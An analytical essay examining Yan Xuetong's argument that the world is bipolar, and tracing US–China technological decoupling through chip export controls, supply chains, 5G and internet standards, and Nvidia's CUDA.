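# Yan Xuetong on technological decoupling, digital standards and a divided global order

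## Yan Xuetong and his case that the world has two superpowers

Yan Xuetong is a Chinese scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He earned his doctorate in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992, later headed Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations, and is now its honorary president. From 2012 to 2023 he was secretary-general of the World Peace Forum, a yearly security conference at Tsinghua. Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, in *YAN Xuetong* (2025), names him as the founder of moral realism, a theory of why some rising states overtake the dominant one. The Chinese newspaper Cankao Xiaoxi, introducing an interview with him, summarized the theory as saying that a rising state succeeds when its political leadership is stronger than the dominant state's.

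Yan has argued for a two-power world for more than a decade, to different audiences. He forecast one in his essay *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One* (2015) and made the academic case in *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020), an article in The Chinese Journal of International Politics. In April 2023 he gave a long speech to Chinese entrepreneurs, *Trajectory of China-U.S. Relations in New International Order* (2023). On 18 April 2024 he lectured at the Danube Institute in Budapest, and Pekingnology published the edited text as *Yan Xuetong on Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy* (2024). Counter-globalization is his name for the trend since 2016 in which governments cut back international economic cooperation. He uses the term again in *A Counter-globalization Order with Historical Regression*, his essay for the autumn 2025 issue of the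 magazine Horizons. His book *Inflection of History: International Configuration and Order 2025–2035* followed in December 2025.

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. By the usual definitions, which the Munich Security Conference sets out, a unipolar system has one great power with no rival, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. Yan distinguishes polarity from international order, by which he means a state of affairs in which countries settle their conflicts without violence and according to shared norms. The existence of two superpowers therefore does not show how well the rules work.

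In Budapest, Yan defined decoupling as the reduction of international cooperation between certain countries. In technological decoupling, governments deliberately cut the trade, investment, research and supply links through which two countries share technology. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products and networks from different makers work together. The internet depends on such standards, because its billions of devices can exchange data only if they follow the same protocols. Standards also confer power. The National Interest's *Cyberspace* points to the high cost of switching, which gives a lasting advantage to whichever country or company moves first.

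### What makes a pole

GDP alone does not make a country a pole, in Yan's account, and Japan is his proof. In 1990, by the figures he gave the entrepreneurs, Japan produced 14 per cent of world output, the United States 26 per cent and China 1 per cent. Yet few people spoke of a Japanese pole. The Soviet Union of the 1980s had a smaller economy than Japan and was a superpower all the same, because it had nuclear weapons and a vast army and outclassed Japan in film, painting and sport. Yan calls this comprehensive power. In the 2015 essay he wrote it as a formula:

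comprehensive national strength = political might × (military might + economic might + cultural might)

Yan summarizes his theory of moral realism in a formula for national strength. Political power multiplies the other three terms, so a government that leads well gets more out of the same army and economy. Yan used the formula to explain how China's strength could have grown faster after 2012 while its GDP growth slowed. But he gave no units for any of the four terms, so nobody can test it with numbers.

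Yan acknowledged in 2015 that China's power was uneven by this standard, because its armed forces had hardly gone beyond perimeter defence and its political and cultural influence did not reach past the Western Pacific. In his speech to the entrepreneurs eight years later, he said that China was now a comprehensive power. His example was China's second place in Olympic gold medals, which is weak evidence for that claim.

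His economic figures are better. By 2022 the American share of world GDP had barely moved, from 26 to 25 per cent, while China's had risen from 1 to 18 per cent, making its economy roughly 70 per cent the size of America's. The other rich countries on his list lost ground to the United States. Yan says Japan's GDP fell from two-thirds of American GDP to less than one-third (his own shares put the starting point nearer a half) and Britain's from just under a fifth to an eighth.

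Evidence for the non-economic half of the test has to come from elsewhere. Cliff Kupchan of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls a system bipolar if the top two states are broadly peers and a substantial gap separates them from the rest. *Bipolarity is Back* (Kupchan, 2022) reports that China spent 84 per cent as much as the United States on research and development in 2019, while Japan, in third place, spent 36 per cent as much as China. The military gap between the top two is much wider. In 2020 China's defence budget was 32 per cent of the American one, and China had about 350 nuclear warheads against 3,750 and a single overseas base against at least 65. But India, the next-largest power, spent only 29 per cent as much on defence as China. Kupchan concludes that the system is bipolar with a pronounced American lead. He has a good precedent for calling such a system bipolar, since Soviet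 GDP in 1970 was only about 40 per cent of American GDP.

The political scientist Jennifer Lind reaches the same conclusion from historical data, in work summarised in an essay from the Japanese institute RIPS. She found that great powers since 1820 typically had 17 to 45 per cent of the leading state's GDP. On a second index, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head so that population counts for less, they typically had 8 to 28 per cent of the leading state's score. China now scores 130 per cent on the first measure and 36 per cent on the second, both higher than the Soviet Union at its peak. The 130 per cent figure must already allow for China's lower prices, since at market exchange rates its economy is still much smaller than the American one. India falls below the threshold for a great power.

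Yan thinks many leaders call the world multipolar out of good manners. An American president who said "bipolar" would be admitting that another country is as powerful as the United States. Russian, Indian, Japanese, Brazilian and European leaders who said it would be belittling themselves, and Chinese leaders would be belittling everybody else. He compares using the word "multipolar" to complimenting a professor on his knowledge. This is a persuasive account of why politicians like the term, but it leaves open whether they are wrong that the world is multipolar.

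Yan cites Emmanuel Macron in support of his case. According to Yan, the French president told a meeting of his diplomats on 27 August 2019 that Western hegemony might be over, that the world would come to revolve around two poles, the United States and China, and that Europe would have to choose between them. Yan adds that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke of a world splitting in two the same year. Macron's remark carries some weight because it was poorly received in France, where multipolarity had been the official expectation since the 1990s. But it was also a warning. Yan also quotes Macron in 2023 calling for European "strategic autonomy" and fearing that Europeans will otherwise end up as vassals, which suggests that Macron still thinks the outcome can be avoided.

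### One per cent against five

In Budapest Yan also argued that the two leaders would pull further ahead. If American GDP grows by 1 per cent, he said, other countries must grow by 5 per cent to match the increase, and if it grows by 2 per cent they must grow by 10. He probably based this on a ratio he published three weeks later in *Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy Option* (2024), where he put the economy of every major power other than China at less than a fifth the size of America's.

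If the American economy is 100 and another economy is 20, American growth of 1 per cent adds 1, and the smaller economy has to grow by 5 per cent to add the same amount. The gap between them is then still 80, but the smaller economy has risen from 20 per cent of the larger to 20.8 per cent. To hold its relative position, it needed to grow by only 1 per cent, the same rate as the United States.

| Growth of the smaller economy (US grows 1%) | Gap afterwards (80 before) | Size relative to the US (20% before) |
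|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.8 | 20.0% |
| 3% | 80.4 | 20.4% |
| 5% | 80.0 | 20.8% |
| 6% | 79.8 | 21.0% |

If the American economy grows by 1 per cent a year and an economy a fifth its size grows by between 1 and 5 per cent, the smaller one falls further behind in dollars but catches up in proportion. If the two start at 100 and 20 and grow by 2 and 5 per cent a year respectively, the gap widens from 80 to about 89 over a decade, while the smaller economy rises from a fifth of the American one to more than a quarter.

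A year earlier, Yan had told the entrepreneurs that status, wealth and strength are all relative and should be compared as proportions. A student whose marks drop from 90 to 80 has nothing to worry about if a rival's drop from 99 to 70. By that standard the 5 per cent bar is far too high, and Yan does not hold China to it. In the Horizons essay he expects American GDP to stay more than $10 trillion ahead of China's until 2035, with the absolute gap possibly growing, while China's GDP rises from 66 per cent of America's to just over 70. Judged by the absolute gap, China would not be catching up either.

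The bipolar thesis does not depend on the Budapest figures, because Japan and Britain also lost ground to the United States in proportional terms. India is harder to explain. Yan thinks it could have the world's third-largest economy by 2027 and still be only a regional power in 2035. Growth rates alone do not support that forecast, so he needs the argument from comprehensive power.

### The case for many poles

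Yan's strongest critics accept that the United States and China come first. Wang Jisi, a veteran scholar at Peking University, describes the world as "two superpowers and many strong powers" but rejects the idea that it has slid into a simple bipolar order, as The Star reported in *Beyond bipolar* (2025). *Social theory and science diplomacy* argues that any bipolarity today is "looser" because the early Cold War began with Europe and Japan in ruins, whereas the two powers now exist alongside the European Union, the G7 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Countries that can feed, arm and finance themselves have less need of a patron. The common view differs from Yan's even at his own university, Tsinghua, where the 2025 report of CISS, a centre for security studies, calls multipolarization a widely shared consensus and says that many people expect a bipolar phase only as a stage on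 the way there.

The European Union is the obvious candidate for a third pole because its economy is on the scale of the top two. Yan replies that Europe as a whole was already that large during the Cold War, yet nobody counted it as a pole then, and everyone called the years after 1991 unipolar even though the EU existed. He concludes that people count the EU as a pole to rescue the idea of multipolarity. This argument works well against anyone who relies on GDP alone, but it does not show that Europe could never become a pole. If Europe built a common army and its own digital industry, it would pass the test that Japan failed.

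Yan's disagreement with Wang Jisi is narrower than it looks. In the 2023 speech, Yan asked why people should not speak of two superpowers and several great powers, which is close to Wang's formula. They still disagree about how much room the strong powers have to act on their own.

### Uneasy peace

Yan has argued for years that the rivalry between the two nuclear-armed superpowers is not a repeat of the Cold War. He holds that the Cold War required mutual nuclear deterrence, a conflict mainly about ideology, and proxy wars as the main way of fighting it, and that only deterrence remains. *Avoiding War, but Always Worried* (2021) argues that ideological expansion no longer brings much benefit because data has become the main economic resource. Unlike oil or land, data accumulates as people use it, so conquering territory or installing a friendly regime adds little to a country's wealth and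 nothing to its cybersecurity. Yan also points out that Washington and Beijing still trade on a scale that Washington and Moscow never did.

Much of this follows from how Yan defines "cold war". Someone who uses the term for any long armed rivalry that stops short of fighting could accept all of his facts and keep the label. Yan does support his distinction with a historical example. Chinese scholars never call the Warring States period a second Spring and Autumn period, although great powers fought for supremacy in both, because the aim had changed from hegemony to annexation.

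Yan's own term for this order is "uneasy peace", which he defined in the 2020 article as one with no direct war between the superpowers and few proxy wars, but with broken agreements, double dealing, cyberattacks and technological decoupling. He expected the underlying bipolar configuration to last at least two decades. His claim about proxy wars has held up least well. In an essay from autumn 2025 he still called them marginal to the rivalry, but ended by predicting that they would proliferate.

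Yan does not expect the two superpowers to run the world together. In Delhi in February 2026, he said that they compete too much to do so, and that the result is a "G-0", a world without leadership, as ThePrint reported in *There can never be a 'G2' with US & China* (2026). The political scientist Zheng Yongnian also sees two superpowers, but he argues that a de facto Group of Two already exists and that the two governments should make it formal, as Orange Wang reported in *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace* (2026).

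### The forecast for 2035

*Inflection of History* extends the argument ten years. In his summary, *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026), Yan expects the rivalry to stay intense and the risk of direct war to be low. The arms race, especially in weapons that use AI, may intensify as the two militaries become more equal. He thinks this would make both sides more careful, because rivals of similar strength tend to answer in kind and so understand each other's strategy. He notes that Washington and Moscow came closer to war early in the Cold War than after they had reached a rough balance. He expects the competition to be more predictable by 2035, whereas in 2021 he called uncertainty its main feature.

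He also forecasts that American credibility may be lower than China's, because allies learned from Donald Trump's re-election that no US foreign policy is sure to last more than four years. China's political and economic influence may equal America's. China would still be weaker in security, since it has no allies and the United States would keep more military partners, though on looser terms.

Read alongside the Horizons figures, Yan's forecast is more about politics than output. A rise from 66 to a little over 70 per cent of American GDP cannot by itself make the gap in comprehensive power "much smaller", as he predicts. The rest of the narrowing has to come from military equipment and from political leadership, the multiplier in his formula. His forecast depends at least as much on bad leadership in Washington as on good leadership in Beijing, so a run of steady American governments would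 prove it wrong even if all its economic figures were right.

The prediction that outsiders can check soonest is that the two governments will build a working mechanism to manage their competition, including senior-level military dialogue. According to Tan (2026), in *A bipolar world is taking shape*, Xi Jinping proposed regular military dialogue and stronger arrangements for crisis communication when he visited Washington in September 2026. This is a proposal from one side, and the prediction still has nine years to run.

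## Why competition over digital technology leads to decoupling

Yan's explanation of decoupling starts with data, the raw material of the digital economy. In 2023, he told the entrepreneurs that a company turns data into wealth in four steps: it collects the data, processes it at high speed, analyses it until it is useful, and sells a service based on it. He stressed the last step because a product that nobody will buy is worthless. When customers use a payment app to hail a taxi or book a restaurant, they also generate new data, so the company starts its next round with more than it had before.

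A country that leads in digital technology gets richer faster and can use the wealth and data to extend its lead. Yan wrote in 2024 that China cannot compete with the United States unless it makes this cycle work.

Yan's main figure is that the digital economy grows 1.5 times as fast as the economy as a whole, and already makes up about half of output in the major countries. If an economy grows by 4 per cent a year and its digital half by 6, the digital share rises to about 60 per cent in a decade. The ratio cannot last for ever, because once the digital share passed two-thirds, the rest of the economy would have to shrink. But the figure applies to every major economy, so it does not show that the leader pulls away from the others. The leader would do so only if new data stayed about as valuable as old data, and often it does not. For example, if a map app has already recorded a million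 journeys across a city, the next thousand add little.

The chip trade follows a similar cycle. Companies sell chips and spend the profits on research to develop better ones. In Pekingnology's text of the Budapest lecture, Yan said that China buys more chips than any other country, so American firms need Chinese customers. But those chips also speed up the growth of China's digital economy, which Washington does not want. Yan concludes that American claims not to want decoupling are only partly true.

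Yan may overrate how much the United States needs sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, eased its policy on some chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that these sales will not delay any American customer's order. That condition makes sense only if chips are scarce, and while they are, a chipmaker that loses a Chinese buyer can probably find another customer. The greater harm to the United States is that the Chinese buyer's money then funds a Chinese rival's research.

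Yan thinks AI makes both cycles matter more. He said in Budapest that one person with AI-powered robots can produce as much as a factory, that armies already use AI-powered weapons, and that a country without advanced digital technology is vulnerable to cyberattack. He concludes that Beijing should compete with Washington in AI rather than over ideology.

This reasoning treats AI as a race with one winner, which is doubtful. Growth from AI depends on how many businesses use it well, and they can do so even if their country did not invent the technology. The supply chains and software behind AI also cross borders, so the gains do not stay with the leader. The military case for a race is stronger, although battlefields rarely offer the predictable conditions in which commercial AI works best. Yan's explanation of why governments decouple can hold even if there is no such race, because it requires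 only that governments believe there is one.

### Small yard, high fence

"Small yard, high fence" is the US policy of tightly restricting a limited set of advanced technologies while leaving other trade open. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, used the phrase before Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, adopted it. Yan sees the policy as partial decoupling. He says the United States tried to contain the Soviet Union in everything from weapons to culture and sport, but contains only China's technology because it wants access to China's consumers. In 2023 he accepted a Treasury official's assurance that the United States would never try to separate the two economies completely, but he expected sanctions on high technology to keep increasing.

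The size of the "small yard" of technologies that the United States withholds from China is open to argument. *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two Chinese economists, cites a three-part test under which a technology belongs in the yard if it is closely related to the military, China is short of it, and the United States is at the frontier. By that test, a technology should leave the yard once China can make its own. But AI has so many military uses that almost any advance in it could qualify.

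Allies help the United States restrict China's access to technology. Yan lists several technology clubs that he says are meant to exclude China. They include a chip alliance of the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and the Clean Network, a programme begun under Donald Trump to keep Chinese firms out of networks, app stores, cloud storage and undersea cables. Yan wrote in 2025 that China cannot copy this method because it has no formal allies. But American allies do not seem to share Washington's aims fully. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that senators were considering a proposal to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

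Yan's best evidence of how much the contest matters to Washington is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. He told the entrepreneurs that it offered $57 billion in subsidies to chipmakers, $24 billion in tax incentives and $200 billion for research and training over five years. The $57 billion figure is too high. The act provides $52.7 billion for the whole semiconductor programme, as *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China’s Countermeasures* reports, and only about $39 billion of that is for subsidies to manufacturers. Most of the $200 billion was only authorized, so Congress still had to approve the money year by year. Yan is right that the act has conditions aimed at China. A company that takes the subsidy may not make any major deal that would strengthen Chinese chipmaking for ten years.

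His argument still holds after the corrections. The United States had long complained at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that China subsidized innovation, and then it did the same. A government that breaks its own principles must think the stakes are high. But the legislation also seeks to attract Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan, so it is both a national subsidy and a way to move allies' production to the United States.

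### Populism and "economic security"

Yan offers a domestic cause for Brexit and for American tariffs on Canada and Mexico, which rivalry with China cannot explain. Globalization made countries richer but less equal, and digital technology widened the gap, because people who work in the digital economy get richer faster than everyone else. He thinks people mind falling behind their neighbours more than being poor. Their resentment feeds populism, and populists blame elites, immigrants and foreign capital.

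Populism changes policy only when populists gain power. Yan illustrates this with an auxiliary police officer in Suzhou who detained a young woman for wearing a kimono. A cleaner standing nearby may have disliked the kimono just as much, he says, but her uniform gave her no authority to act.

Populists in office then justify cutting foreign ties in the name of "economic security". Yan objects that the term has no limits, since even a new McDonald's threatens the economic security of every Chinese restaurant on the street. Washington formally tied economic security to national security in 2018, and Yan finds that the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India have since used the same reasoning. He adds that governments also copied one another, which reinforced the trend.

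He separates three terms that newspapers often mix up:

- Anti-globalization is the opposition of ordinary citizens and small firms that cannot compete with multinationals. Occupy Wall Street is his example. These people have no sovereign power, so they could not stop globalization.
- De-globalization is what governments do when they reduce their dependence on other countries, as Britain did with Brexit and the United States did with its 2018 trade war against China.
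- Counter-globalization is the resulting trend. In 2023 Yan described it as popular demand joined to government policy, and in 2025 as what emerges when major powers adopt de-globalization policies towards each other.

The domestic explanation has gaps. Yan says globalization also angered poorer states, because the G20 countries hold 85 per cent of world output. Yet the retreat began in Britain and the United States, both G20 members. His examples of populists in power are Trump and Boris Johnson, but Biden signed the CHIPS Act. A populist government also tends to cut ties with every country, including allies, while a government worried about a rival cuts a few important ties with that rival. The American tariffs on allies look like populism and the chip controls look like rivalry, so an election could end the tariffs and leave the chip controls in place.

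This makes it hard to say how long the trend will last. In a 2023 speech, Yan argued that the reversal of globalization would last at least as long as globalization itself, which had run for more than 20 years up to 2016. Elsewhere in the speech he expected it to last at least ten more years. In his 2025 essay he predicts that it will continue for at least a decade, possibly two or three, and that its peak is still more than ten years away. He bases this on the length of earlier orders, about 20 years between the world wars and 40 for the Cold War. These are a weak basis for a forecast, since a world war ended the first period and the collapse of the Soviet Union ended the second.

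### Supply chains and dual circulation

Companies have followed their governments. While travelling in Europe in 2023, Yan heard a lot about "friend-shoring", which means keeping suppliers only in countries with stable political relations. A firm that once had suppliers in 50 countries might cut that to 30.

The European Union joined in later than the other big economies. Yan dates this to 11 March 2022, less than a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the EU decided to depend less on outsiders for food, chips, medicines, raw materials and digital technology. He told the entrepreneurs that Europe would make these things entirely within its borders, which overstates the change. Yan himself reports that a year later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of diversifying trade and investment to rely less on particular countries. Under that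 policy, Europe could still trade as much as before, with more partners.

China's answer is "dual circulation", a strategy that puts the domestic economy first and treats foreign trade as a supplement. Yan describes it as building complete industrial chains at home, which foreign politics cannot interrupt. He presents it as a response to other countries' policies, but it also fits his own definition of de-globalization. Beijing still calls for open trade. He finds this natural because China gained more from globalization than any other country.

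Yan advised Chinese firms to treat counter-globalization as normal and not wait for it to pass. He also saw an opportunity in it, because a more expensive or worse product can survive when customers cannot buy the best one at the lowest price.

Such supply chains are hard to untangle. Samsung assembles phones in Vietnam, for example, but some of the components still come from China. Moving final assembly out of China changes the country of origin on the label more than it reduces dependence on China.

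### Chip controls in 2025 and 2026

AI chips are the best place to test Yan's account, because both governments have intervened there heavily. American policy has not tightened steadily, contrary to his expectation. At the end of October 2025 the two countries reached a truce. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November. The rule had extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. China's bargaining power here came from minerals, although Yan says that data has become the main source of wealth.

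Two months later BIS eased its policy on selling China the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, and similar products. It had presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales, but now it would judge each application separately, under strict conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, an American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. BIS said it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. With the cap, BIS looks like it is trying to keep both the sales and the technological lead, which is roughly what Yan's dilemma would lead us to expect.

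Washington seems to have wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve them faster. But few chips had shipped by July 2026, when Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

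Chinese policy explains much of the decoupling in AI chips. The Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was encouraging firms to buy domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to Nvidia's chip sales to China. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) adds that Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. In this case the United States offered to sell and China held back, which does not fit Yan's portrayal of China as the defender of open trade and the United States as the country that cuts ties.

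Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026 it had 34 per cent and its Chinese rival Huawei had 28, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Hardly any of these can have been H200s, so most were presumably weaker models.

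Huawei's rise supports Yan's advice about poorer products. It also shows the sales and research cycle working against the United States, since money that once went to Nvidia now pays for Chinese chip design. But Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's in quality, despite their market share. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had taken more than half of the Chinese market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

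Chinese firms have looked for other ways to get that computing power, such as renting it abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China. American authorities have not proved this, but the rental business alone shows that Chinese firms still want American chips.

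The United States has moved to close these routes. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). In November it added a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

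The new rule requires a licence for chips that a supplier knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of a chip's computing power. The January policy covers single chips of up to 21,000 units, so the threshold equals about 570 of the most powerful chips it covers. The law firm sees a clear tightening since October 2022, although it came "in fits and starts". Yan correctly predicted this direction, but he also expected no reversals, and there have been some.

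He also said that American policy towards China would be much the same whoever was president. Trump's handling of Megaspeed counts against this. ABC News reported that Trump suggested the Commerce Department may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. A president who values good relations can evidently delay the controls, even if he still regards China as a rival.

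Chips are only one measure of decoupling. By 2025 American and Chinese institutions were running fewer joint research projects, and Chinese papers cited American research less often. Chinese AI still relied heavily on American work on basic methods, while the United States relied on Chinese manufacturing for robotics. Yan describes the overall situation as "deglobalization without complete decoupling", which fits this evidence well.

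### Fear of subversion as the cause

In *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, Ziyuan Wang (2025) of China Foreign Affairs University attributes the same break to a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures alarm another state, whose response then alarms the first. Each state fears subversion, meaning hostile action inside a country to weaken it or change its policy. Data flows make subversion easier because a foreign government can spread propaganda, break into computer systems, or search stolen records for officials it might blackmail or bribe.

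In Wang's account, China moved first, for defensive reasons. After Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence collected data, Beijing feared for the security of its regime and set up a central body for cybersecurity in 2014. A later law made operators of critical systems store important data inside China. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, officials in Washington began to see China's control of data as a means of subversion. They restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and moved against TikTok and WeChat in 2020. Beijing took this as proof of hostility and sped up work on its own digital infrastructure, including a state digital currency.

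Wang argues against the view that the two countries are in a zero-sum contest for technological supremacy. He points out that one country's use of data does not reduce what is left for others, so there is no fixed stock to fight over. Yan starts from the same property of data but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks what matters is who turns data into wealth faster.

Wang's other argument is about timing. Under Barack Obama the two governments quarrelled over Google's withdrawal from mainland China and over hacking, but neither pursued technological decoupling. In 2015 they even reached an agreement on cyber behaviour, and Chinese cyberattacks then fell sharply. Wang argues that if competition for supremacy alone explained decoupling, it would have begun before there was a scare about subversion. This is good evidence against the view that decoupling was inevitable. It is weaker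 evidence against Yan, because his theory predicts that American worry would grow as China's technology industry grew stronger, and that industry was much stronger in 2018 than in 2010.

The two explanations fit different parts of the policy. Fear of subversion explains the action against apps and telephone networks well, since these carry the private data of millions of people, but it is a weak explanation for the chip controls, because a Chinese company gains no data about American voters by buying an H200. Another agreement like the one of 2015 could ease the disputes over apps and networks if Wang is right, but no promise about handling data would persuade Washington to sell China its best chips.

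## Rival digital standards and shared rules for AI

Technical standards determine whether products from different makers work together. Yan treats them as part of the same rivalry as export controls, which limit which chips a country can buy, but he has said much less about standards, mostly in a newspaper column and a press briefing.

In his January 2020 column *China-US competition in digital era*, Yan wrote that superpowers since the Cold War have competed to create international rules, and that the rules that now mattered most were those for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. He compared China and the United States to Airbus and Boeing, locked in a stalemate, and said neither country could write global rules for the digital sector alone.

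Yan's clearest statement on digital standards is in *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize*, the text of a press briefing from June 2023. A month earlier, the Biden administration had published a national strategy on standards for critical and emerging technology. Yan said that competition had now reached the level of standards, and that the aim was to have one's own standard adopted most widely. He used the term path dependence to describe how people who have built their work around a standard stay with it because changing it causes incompatibility. His example, the difference between 3-nanometre and 24-nanometre chips, was a poor one, because those numbers refer to generations of manufacturing, and a phone with an older chip can still call a phone with a newer one.

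Yan describes a contest to supply a single world standard. The idea of a split comes from António Guterres, whom Yan quoted to the entrepreneurs in 2023. In 2019 Guterres spoke of two competing worlds, each with its own currency, trade rules, internet and AI capacities. In 2021 he feared that the world was creeping towards two sets of technology rules and two approaches to developing AI. Yan takes these speeches as confirmation that a bipolar structure already exists, because in his view a Secretary-General cannot say things that most member states reject. But Guterres was warning about a split that could happen. In his 2023 speech to the General Assembly, published by the United Nations, he said the world was "inching ever closer" to a Great Fracture that threatened a single, open internet. He evidently thought the internet was still undivided four years after his first warning.

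### How a standard divides a market

Splitting a common standard reduces the number of possible connections between devices. If 100 devices share a standard, each can connect to 99 others, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. If they divide into two incompatible groups, many of those pairs can no longer connect.

| How 100 devices divide | Pairs that can connect | Partners for a device in the larger group | Partners for a device in the smaller group |
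|---|---|---|---|
| One standard | 4,950 | 99 | – |
| 90 and 10 | 4,050 | 89 | 9 |
| 50 and 50 | 2,450 | 49 | 49 |

In the uneven split, each device in the small group loses 90 partners, while each device in the large group loses only 10. So if a small country leaves the common standard, each of its users loses far more than each user elsewhere. China would still lose something by leaving, but its size would make the loss easier to bear, and engineers can often build gateways that translate between two systems.

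Switching costs then keep users on the standard they already have. Suppose a rival standard would save a phone company $50 million a year, but the new equipment would cost $1 billion and last ten years. The company would save only $500 million over the decade, so it keeps its current standard even though the rival is better.

In *技术权威与数字时代的国际技术竞争* (2023), a study of mobile communications, Shen Yi and Gong Yunmu of Fudan University argue that a country gains "technological authority" when it locks in the path of a technology and the rules for governing it. Other countries then follow voluntarily, without threats or payment, until there is a disruptive breakthrough. Yan is more optimistic about latecomers. He said in his 2020 column that network technologies last less than ten years and that both countries start level each time a new one appears. This is hard to reconcile with his later point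 about path dependence, unless lock-in is strong within a generation of technology but weak between generations, as China's rise in 5G suggests it may be.

Patents also give companies a financial stake in standards. A standard-essential patent covers an invention that every product must use to meet a standard, so its owner can collect royalties from competitors. AICGS's *A Transatlantic Approach to Global Technology Standards Competition with China?* adds that under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments are to base their technical regulations on international standards whenever possible. If a company gets its invention into an international standard, national laws may therefore require it too.

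### 5G and the ban on Huawei

Most 5G specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership in which companies from many countries propose and agree on the technology. ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021) concluded that the process seemed to work well, but that American officials were right to be wary of Chinese attempts to manipulate it. Chinese companies have benefited from the process. They hold a third of the world's standard-essential 5G patents, according to Asia Times.

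In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to the companies listed. Caixin's *China and the U.S. Won’t Go to War* (2020) reported that a year later the Commerce Department was drafting a rule to let American firms sit on standards bodies alongside Huawei. The rule looks more like self-interest than the possible softening towards Huawei that Caixin saw in it, because a company that stays off a standards body cannot get its own technology into the standard.

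A ban on Huawei equipment removes one seller from a market but leaves the standard intact. Networks in countries that ban Huawei and in countries that buy from it can both follow the 3GPP specifications, and a traveller's phone will work on both. A country that bans Huawei may even keep using inventions Huawei has patented, since the standard requires them. Yan complained to Caixin that the United States was creating obstacles to Chinese 5G, by which he meant the American ban and the campaign to persuade allies to copy it. Neither shows that the standard is breaking up. He expected Washington to concentrate on 6G next, because China already led in 5G. Two incompatible versions of 6G would be much better evidence for the split that Guterres fears.

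In 2019 China proposed something close to a separate internet when its engineers presented "New IP", a replacement for the internet's existing design, at a United Nations telecommunications forum. Tews and Hogg (2025), in *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, describe New IP as a government-controlled system built for surveillance and censorship, and use it as a warning that the United States should take standards more seriously. But China shelved the plan after Western governments opposed it, which suggests that the shared standards process could still stop a proposal of this kind.

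Since then, China has mostly tried to gain influence inside the existing bodies. Sun Zhenmin, a doctoral student at Tsinghua, traces three stages in *中国参与国际标准的全球治理* (2025), a study of China's part in governing international standards. China first changed its domestic system to fit international institutions, then tried to make those institutions fit its own system, and now works to connect the two. Between 2011 and 2020, its share of committee secretariats rose by 73 per cent at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and by 67 per cent at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), according to Qiu (2023), *数字时代中美价值观竞争透视*, a study of how China and the United States compete over values. Qiu does not give the starting shares, so these growth rates do not show that China controls either body.

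Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, worry about the American response as well as about China, because an overreaction could undermine the system that Washington wants to protect. Strong forces also hold that system together. Geng (2021), in *网络空间技术标准建设及其对国际宏观规则制定的启示*, an article on technical standards for cyberspace, argues that global supply chains and the private organizations that run the internet's core resources keep pushing towards common technical standards even while governments fail to agree on political rules.

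### CUDA and China's AI standards

The supplier and the standard are harder to separate in AI chips. Nvidia owns CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on its chips, and no committee agreed on it as a standard. Much AI software depends on CUDA, so a company that switches to Huawei's chips may have to rewrite and retest its code even if the new chips are fast enough.

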